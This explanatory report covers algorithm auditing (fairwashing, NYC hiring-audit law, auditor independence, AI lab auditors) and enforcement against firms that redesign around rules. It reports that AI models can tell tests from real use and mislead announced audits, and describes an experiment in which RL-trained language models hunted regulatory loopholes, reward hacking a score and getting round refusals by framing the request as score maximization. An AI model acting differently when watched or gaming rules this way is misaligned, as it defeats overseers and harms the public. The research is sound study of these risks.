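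Asking the firm to explain its decisions doesn't solve the problem. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) compare the firm to a nightclub bouncer who turns away a customer because of their skin color but says it's because they are wearing white shoes. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that a single explanation can never expose such a lie, because the firm can always construct a lawful rule that would have produced the same decision and give that rule as its explanation.

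Two decisions can expose a false explanation. If a bouncer turns someone away for wearing white shoes but admits someone else in white shoes, the shoes weren't the real reason. To test how hard it is to find such contradictory pairs, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on the records of 1,000 German bank customers, then swapped details that a lender might want to use secretly. Swapping employment, age, foreign status, and sex and marital status all at once changed 4.25% of decisions, while swapping only sex and marital status changed 0.27%.

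They calculate that a customer would need 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second to be 99% confident of finding a contradiction. A simpler calculation from the average rates gives about 106 and 1,700. A regulator could run that many tests, but a rejected borrower probably couldn't, and a firm can limit how many queries each account sends.

### What questions alone can prove

A firm can also answer honestly and change its algorithm afterwards. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, assume that it must still give the same answers to the auditor's questions, in case the auditor asks again. Suppose a group has 200 members, and the auditor asks about 100 of them at random. The firm approves 50, so the auditor estimates an approval rate of 50%. The firm can then reject the 100 members the auditor didn't ask about, which lowers the true rate to 25% without contradicting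 its answers.

If an auditor knows what kind of rule a firm uses, it can prevent the firm from changing the rule after the audit while staying consistent with its answers. If a lender approves everyone above some income, ten well-chosen questions can find the cutoff among 1,000 possibilities, because each answer rules out half of those that remain. The lender can't move the cutoff later without contradicting an answer. Yan and Zhang give a general method for choosing the best questions, but it requires too much computation to be practical. They also offer a faster one.

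Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, point out that even the faster method involves training many copies of the kind of model under audit, which takes a lot of computation for a large model. They also prove that if the firm's model is flexible enough to fit any set of answers, no way of choosing questions does better than picking them at random, because the answer about one applicant reveals nothing about the answer for another. Many modern models are nearly this flexible.

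These results assume that the firm answers honestly during the audit. If the firm can lie, and the auditor sees only an interface that the firm controls, no number of questions is enough to detect the lies, according to *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023). False answers that meet the legal standard look just like true answers from a firm that complies.

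### What a second source adds

The auditor therefore needs evidence that the firm can't tailor to the audit, such as the answers its service gives ordinary customers. In a simulation by Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, a model approved women at 24% of the rate for men, below the auditor's 80% standard. To pass, the firm falsely reported approving about 32% of the women it rejected. The auditor checked the firm's answers to 127 of its 750 queries against the public service, where it had to guess each person's gender from their first name and was right 94.2% of the time. It caught the firm in 70% of audits, using a test calibrated to accuse honest firms 5% of the time.

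The auditor has to work out independently how many mismatches to expect from an honest firm, because a firm that supplies this figure can inflate it to hide manipulation.

Users can provide a second source by donating copies of what the service showed them. The Markup collected such copies from a paid panel of Facebook users in 2020 and 2021. A firm can't treat donors specially if it doesn't know who they are. However, donors may not be typical users, and the auditor has to match the donated cases to its own questions.

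It also helps if the auditor already knows the right answer in some cases, such as a harmless post that any fair moderation system should allow. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2025) prove that a firm with the same information could always choose answers that look both fair and accurate, so the firm must not have it. If the cases are secret, false answers show up as an unusual number of errors. The researchers simulated audits with up to 5,000 cases in four settings. A larger audit eventually left no room to hide a gap between groups in only the easiest setting, recognizing smiles in photographs. In the other three, honest models made so many mistakes that some false answers could pass as ordinary errors.

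Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues propose hiding the questions even while the firm answers them. The firm first commits to its answers for a large pool of cases. The auditor then reads a random selection of the answers using private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique that prevents the firm from learning which ones were read. The auditor includes some cases whose true answers it already has from elsewhere. The table shows the estimated effect with 50 such cases, when the firm wants to hide half of the gap between two groups.

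| Task and groups | Answers falsified, questions known | Answers falsified, questions hidden | Chance of detection, questions known | Chance of detection, questions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting reoffending, by race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Predicting credit default, by gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Detecting hate speech, by language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Hiding the questions often nearly doubled the chance of detection, but that chance was still tiny for hate speech, where the gap was small and one group made up only 8% of the cases. The improvement also depends on the firm being cautious. The firm needs to hide only half the gap, but the figures imply that it erases all of it from the pool in case the auditor's random selection is unfavorable. A firm willing to risk failing the audit would falsify fewer answers and be harder to catch.

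Auditors who can inspect a system's internals can find manipulation directly. In 2017 Moritz Contag and colleagues analyzed Volkswagen's engine software and found code that compared a car's progress with the profiles of known test cycles. An auditor of an algorithm could likewise examine the model and the records of its decisions about real customers, but would still have to confirm that the model examined is the one used for customers.

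Software might eventually detect dishonest answers without such access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains a detector on about 1,050 small simulated models to recognize when a developer passes off its model's response to one input as the response to another. Using a detector like this on commercial systems would probably require realistic examples of manipulation, which are hard to get.

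### New York City's audit law

New York City has required audits of some hiring software since July 2023, under Local Law 144. Employers must have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year, and they must publish a summary and notify candidates, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If software advances 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

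*Null Compliance* (2024) measured employers' compliance about five months after the law took effect. Acting as job seekers, 155 students searched for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a separate count of 19 audits published in the first six months.

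These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether its software is covered. An employer with no published audit may use no such software, may consider itself exempt, or may have posted the report where the students didn't find it. It may also have run an audit and kept the results private.

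Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, possibly because employers with worse results didn't publish theirs. A low ratio could help someone sue for discrimination, and a discrimination case can cost much more than the fine for not publishing. That fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. An employer with bad results might therefore choose not to publish even if it expected the city to catch it.

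The city was also unlikely to catch it. *Null Compliance* reports that enforcement relied on complaints, but job seekers rarely know whether software covered by the law has assessed them. The New York State Comptroller later reviewed enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance at the same companies, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. Some companies may account for several of these, and none is a proven violation, but the difference suggests that the city missed many problems. The review called enforcement "ineffective", according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), and the city has promised to be more proactive.

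Even a published audit may reveal little about how the software treats real applicants. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules do not specify how auditors get access to the algorithm, what evidence they collect, or whether they examine only the software or the whole hiring process. Most employers rent the software, so they and their auditors usually cannot inspect the vendor's model or training data.

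### Who chooses and pays the auditor

New York bars auditors from having a financial stake in the employer, but the employer still chooses and pays them. An auditor that reports bad results may lose the next year's work. Employers have few auditors to choose from, since three firms produced more than half of the published reports, according to AI Audits USA.

The best evidence that it matters who chooses and pays the auditor comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported in 2013 on an experiment with 473 industrial plants, which normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were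 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited reduced their emissions. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

After the Volkswagen scandal, the EU kept a system in which carmakers pay for approval tests, but added checks that they don't control. Since September 2020, national authorities have had to test a minimum number of cars already on the market. The European Commission can also run its own tests and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car.

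On December 3, 2026, Trump administration officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates for an accord signed in September. Each company agreed to set up a team and hire an outside auditor by December 31 to check how safe its models are, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. By the same date, the companies will announce how they plan to introduce technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then.

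Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the labs' commitments are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract, before the auditor has examined anything. The commitments also don't specify what the auditor may inspect, who sees its findings, or whether the company can replace it after a critical report.

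AI models can sometimes tell tests from real use, so an auditor that relies only on announced tests may be misled. The auditor could also send questions through ordinary customer accounts and compare the answers with those from the announced tests. Records of how the models behaved with real users would help too, if the auditor could choose which records to see.

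## Regulation: firms that redesign around the rule

After paying a fine, a firm can change the practice it was fined for just enough that the regulator has to find it again. The inspection game in the previous section leaves this out because it treats each violation as a separate event.

According to *can we rely on law*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Nvidia designed its A800 and H800 chips to get around the export limits that the US government set on AI chips in 2022. The government set new limits in 2023, Nvidia responded with the H20 chip, and a new licensing scheme followed in 2025. Nvidia designed these chips to comply with the rules in force at the time, while other firms redesign a practice that is still illegal in its new form and hope the regulator won't recognize it.

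### Three outcomes and a threshold

Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, model a firm whose redesigned practice is still a violation. The regulator first commits to a detection technology, and the firm decides whether to start the harmful practice. If the regulator catches and fines the firm, the firm can stop, or it can pay for a redesign that the regulator has to detect anew. Because the fine has an upper limit, there are three possible outcomes:

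- Full compliance: the firm never starts.
- Harm until recognition: the firm starts, then stops when the regulator catches it.
- Persistent redesign: the firm launches a new version each time the regulator catches it.

As a simplified example, with numbers that are not from the paper, suppose a practice earns a firm 10 more per period than obeying the rule would. The regulator detects it with probability p in each period, the fine is 20, and a redesign costs 30. A new version lasts 1/p periods on average, so it earns 10/p before the regulator catches it. The redesign and the fine together cost 50, so redesigning is profitable when 10/p exceeds 50, or p is below 0.2. The first version needs no redesign, so starting the practice is profitable when 10/p exceeds 20, or p is below 0.5.

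The table applies this to 1,000 identical firms.

| Chance of detection per period | What the firms do | Cases over ten periods | Firms still using the practice after ten periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Redesign when caught | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.19 | Redesign when caught | 1,900 | 1,000 |
| 0.21 | Stop when caught | 905 | 95 |
| 0.51 | Never start | 0 | 0 |

Raising p from 0.1 to 0.19 nearly doubles the caseload but doesn't reduce the harm to the public. The regulator collects more in fines, and the firms spend more on redesign. Raising p to 0.21 makes redesign unprofitable, so firms drop out and the caseload falls by more than half.

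In Jin and colleagues' model, investment in AI monitoring also can end persistent redesign only above a threshold. Below that threshold, it may just create more work. A regulator that expanded monitoring gradually and measured harm after each step might conclude at 0.19 that monitoring doesn't work.

Firms can also use AI. If it cuts the cost of a redesign from 30 to 5, redesign pays when 10/p exceeds 25, so p has to exceed 0.4 to deter it. To keep the threshold at 0.2, lawmakers would have to raise the fine from 20 to 45. If redesign became free, the threshold would rise to 0.5, the same as for starting at all, so any firm that found it worthwhile to start would keep redesigning indefinitely.

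The threshold is sharp partly because the firms are identical. A firm that pays 50 for a redesign would stop redesigning at a detection rate of about 0.14, and one that pays 10 would stop only at about 0.33. With a mixture of firms, harm would fall gradually between those rates. The model shows that persistent redesign can be rational, but it doesn't estimate how many firms do it.

### Flags that nobody has time to check

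Software can flag suspicious conduct, but a person often has to confirm the violation before the regulator can impose a fine. Georgetown Law's *Rebooting Administrative Enforcement for the Information Economy* (2026) argues that US federal agencies lack the resources and legal authority to police the information economy, and can't see enough of how firms operate.

Suppose software flags 30% of the 1,000 firms each period and also flags 300 law-abiding firms. Staff have time to review 300 of the 600 flags and pick them at random. They confirm 150 violations, so each of the 1,000 firms has a 15% chance of a fine, and the firms keep redesigning.

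If the false flags fell from 300 to 100, staff would review 300 of 400 flags and confirm 225 violations. That would raise the chance of a fine to 22.5%, enough to make redesign unprofitable. Making the software twice as sensitive wouldn't help if it also doubled the false flags, because staff would still confirm only 150 violations. Jin and colleagues likewise conclude that when human review is the bottleneck, the false-positive rate matters as much as the intensity of detection.

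*Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI*, a legal article with a similar framework, distinguishes detection from recognition. An agency might already have a company's pricing data without realizing that a new algorithm keeps prices as high as the one it replaced. Effective enforcement then depends on how quickly the agency learns new patterns. According to the article, the same problem arises with phishing, robocalls and investment scams, where there is less doubt about what is illegal.

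The article concludes that existing agencies should become more adaptive, and that frustration with case-by-case enforcement doesn't necessarily justify broad new rules. Georgetown Law proposes a new bureau to help agencies write and enforce orders that require a firm to redesign its product. If such an order prohibited a harmful result instead of a specific design, the agency might not have to build a new case against every version, though it would still have to notice that the harm was continuing.

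### Searching rules for loopholes

Finding a way around a rule used to take a lot of expensive human time. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested how well a small open model could do it. The study, led from King's College London, used 72 simulated sets of rules. For 32 of them, the researchers took real regulations and removed later amendments that had closed loopholes. Another 20 were invented rules with planted loopholes, and the last 20 set those invented rules in fictional worlds.

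The model read the rules and the scoring system, then wrote plans to get a high score. Nobody told it to look for loopholes. A second LLM translated each plan into actions from a fixed list, worked out their effects and calculated the score. Reinforcement learning then made high-scoring plans more likely. When a plan exploited a loophole, software wrote a patch to close it, and later plans had to comply with every patch so far.

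In the 32 real regulations, the trained model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that the amendments had closed. The same model found 54% without training when the researchers sampled many plans, so the 61% figure overstates the effect of training. Four other small open models found 46% to 52% after training.

The real loopholes were public knowledge, so the model may have reproduced some of them from its training data. It also found 52% of the loopholes planted in the fictional worlds, where it couldn't rely on familiar names. But those loopholes followed patterns from the academic literature, so the result doesn't fully rule out memorization.

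Increasing the penalties in the scoring system up to 20-fold delayed the first loophole but hardly changed how many the model found, probably because a plan that obeys the letter of the rules seldom triggers a penalty. The models' safeguards didn't help much either, since models often refused a direct request for loopholes but almost never refused to maximize a score. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* points out that even an AI system that always follows the law could exploit loopholes, because they are legal by definition.

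### What happened after the patches

Liu and colleagues continued the cycle of loopholes and patches for 100 rounds on five of the real regulations, including rules on drug patents, credit cards and government purchasing. The model kept finding loopholes, between 12 and 65 per regulation. Later plans often reused earlier mechanisms but described them in language closer to the patches. The researchers explain that many patches banned the visible form of a plan without changing what made it profitable.

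The patches had some effect. In most of the five regulations, the best score came early, and later plans earned less. In the final round, no plans passed in four of the regulations, and 17% passed in the fifth. This suggests that patching can make loopholes less valuable even if it doesn't stop the search for them. But the drug-patent rules had 58 patches by the end, and real companies would have had to read and follow them all, even if they had no interest in loopholes.

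An LLM wrote the patches, and human lawmakers might have addressed the underlying problem better. The experiment also had no courts, investigators or competing laws, any of which could stop a plan that worked in the simulation. Carrying out a real plan takes money and other people's cooperation, whereas the simulation set each action's effects in advance. Liu and colleagues describe their results as evidence of a mechanism, not a measure of economic damage. They tested only small open models, though, and today's strongest models would probably find more loopholes.

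*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested models on 36 known US strategies for reducing tax. It calls a strategy "viable" if its legal basis is reasonable enough that it may avoid penalties, and "correct" if it would hold up in court. Many strategies are viable but not correct, and taxpayers who use them hope to avoid an audit.

The researchers also changed one step in each strategy so that the strategy clearly failed. Three leading models of 2025 rated between 12 and 20 of the 36 broken strategies as viable, often by assuming facts they had not been given. No model consistently produced workable strategies from scratch, although an earlier model, OpenAI's o1-preview, produced one that appeared to be new. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the error rates are out of date. The apparently new strategy matters more than those rates because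 a taxpayer needs only one that works.

### Cheaper compliance

O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) argue in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* that AI can also make it cheaper to obey the rules. They cite an estimate that regulatory tasks account for 1.34% of the average US firm's labor costs. AI systems could track changes in the law, turn them into internal procedures, file reports and train employees. Some burdens would remain, such as physical security, work that must involve a person, and mandatory waiting periods.

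Cheaper compliance could offset cheaper evasion. In the earlier illustration, the practice earned 10 more per period than obeying the rule. Suppose AI cuts the cost of a redesign to 5 but also makes obeying the rule so much cheaper that the practice's advantage falls to 5. Redesign then pays when 5/p exceeds 25, so the threshold for p returns to 0.2. This works only if the violation is attractive because compliance is expensive; automating a company's paperwork, for example, doesn't make price-fixing less profitable.

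O'Keefe and Frazier also propose "automatability triggers", which would delay a regulation until software could largely automate compliance with it. Their sample trigger, for a law on AI models that could help people engineer pathogens, requires a tool that costs at most $10,000 per model and misclassifies at most 1% of the models the law covers and at most 1% of those it doesn't. The delay would spare small companies from paying for expert evaluations, but they acknowledge that it would leave the public unprotected if dangerous models arrived before the tool did.

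Under one proposal, firms using approved compliance software could face fewer inspections, or a court could presume they had complied unless someone showed otherwise. Firms that gave the software misleading information would lose these benefits. But the software is also an automated grader, so a firm that can run it in private may keep adjusting its records until they pass. Regulators could reduce this risk by logging every run and comparing the records with evidence from outside the firm.

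### Testing a law before it passes

Liu and colleagues propose that regulators search for loopholes before a rule takes effect, with human experts checking what the software finds. The legislature might not need to train a model, since sampling plans from an untrained one worked nearly as well on the real regulations.

The drug-patent rules show what such a search might produce. The first patch matched a reform that Congress passed in 2003, and the next ones matched a restriction that followed from a 2013 Supreme Court decision. Later patches resembled bills that Congress still hasn't passed. The model may have read about all of these reforms, so the matches may not show foresight, and the researchers caution that the order of patches won't always match history.

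Blair-Stanek and colleagues' 36 strategies each took at least nine hours of expert work to write out and verify. At that rate, checking the 64 loopholes that the model found in the drug-patent rules would take about 580 hours. That is a lot of work for a legislative committee, but it would cost much less than a badly drafted tax or drug law.

Finding 60% of a law's loopholes in advance doesn't necessarily reduce evasion by 60%, because firms can use the rest. An advance search helps most if firms search with similar models, since they would tend to find the loopholes that lawmakers had already closed. This advantage may not last. *can we rely on law* describes a hypothetical bill that lawmakers draft with the best model available, and in which newer models find many loopholes within three months. Lawmakers can improve their chances by working in private with stronger models than companies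 have, but they would also need a way to amend the law quickly.

### Precise rules and broad standards

Lawmakers can write a broad standard instead of trying to close every loophole in advance. A standard states a principle, such as a duty for companies to act reasonably, and leaves a court or regulator to apply it later. A precise rule, by contrast, specifies what people must do, such as pay a given tax rate by a given date.

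Tax law uses both specific rules and general standards. Of Blair-Stanek and colleagues' 36 strategies, 21 relied on a clever reading of the legal text to avoid tax altogether. Many countries have a general anti-avoidance clause for such cases, which can cancel the tax savings from an arrangement even if it follows every specific rule. Britain's, adopted in 2013, covers arrangements that can't reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action. In 2010 the US Congress wrote a similar judge-made doctrine into the tax code. Where it applies, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position and have a substantial purpose, both apart from its effect on income tax.

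In the redesign illustration, the fine of 20 applies only if the new version is illegal. Under a precise rule, the new version may be legal until lawmakers amend the rule. If the amendment takes 12 periods, a redesign that costs 30 earns 120 with no risk of a fine, however good the regulator's monitoring is. A broad standard can cover the new version from the start.

A standard still needs a penalty, because a taxpayer who loses only the tax savings when a strategy fails in court has little reason not to try it. The US law therefore adds a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer didn't disclose the transaction. Having a reasonable legal basis for the strategy is no defense.

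*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) compares precise and vague rules in a simulation of firms that learn which strategies are profitable. Making the rules precise and machine-readable raised the share of firms operating just inside the legal limit from 37% to 41%, and the average harm to consumers from 0.175 to 0.202 on the simulation's scale. Regularly updating the rules reduced harm only to 0.194. A design that combined less predictable audits with intervention when harm appeared reduced it to 0.177, without more audits overall.

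The intervention based on harm accounted for most of the reduction in harm. In a smaller set of runs, removing it raised harm from 0.177 to 0.197, while removing the unpredictability in audits raised it only to 0.179. These numbers don't describe any real industry, and the simulation assumes that strategies close to the limit are cheaper for firms and worse for consumers. But it shows how a precise rule could work alongside a broader check on results.

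The vague rules led to no more harm than the best precise design, but the simulation's measure of harm leaves out what uncertainty costs honest firms. Suppose a company is considering a genuine reorganization worth 10, and there is a 30% chance that a court will later treat it as tax avoidance and impose a cost of 40. The expected cost is 12, so the company abandons a useful and possibly lawful plan. Under a precise rule, it would have known in advance how the plan would be treated. Large companies can pay for better legal advice about what a court is likely to decide, so small ones may bear more of this cost.

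Legal systems therefore tend to use precise rules for common situations and standards for unusual ones, as *can we rely on law* explains. AI may make that division harder to maintain, because a court can take weeks to consider whether one unusual arrangement violates a standard, and AI could design one for each of thousands of firms. The firms could keep using their arrangements while they waited for a ruling, much like flagged firms when nobody has time to check the flags.

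Tax authorities can restore some predictability by ruling on a proposed transaction in advance. O'Keefe and Frazier expect that regulators' AI systems could answer requests for guidance almost instantly. Quick answers would help an honest company decide whether to reorganize, but they would also let another company submit hundreds of variations to find the exact limit of what the authority allows. The authority could discourage this by limiting the number of requests and requiring each company to identify itself and describe a transaction it plans to make.
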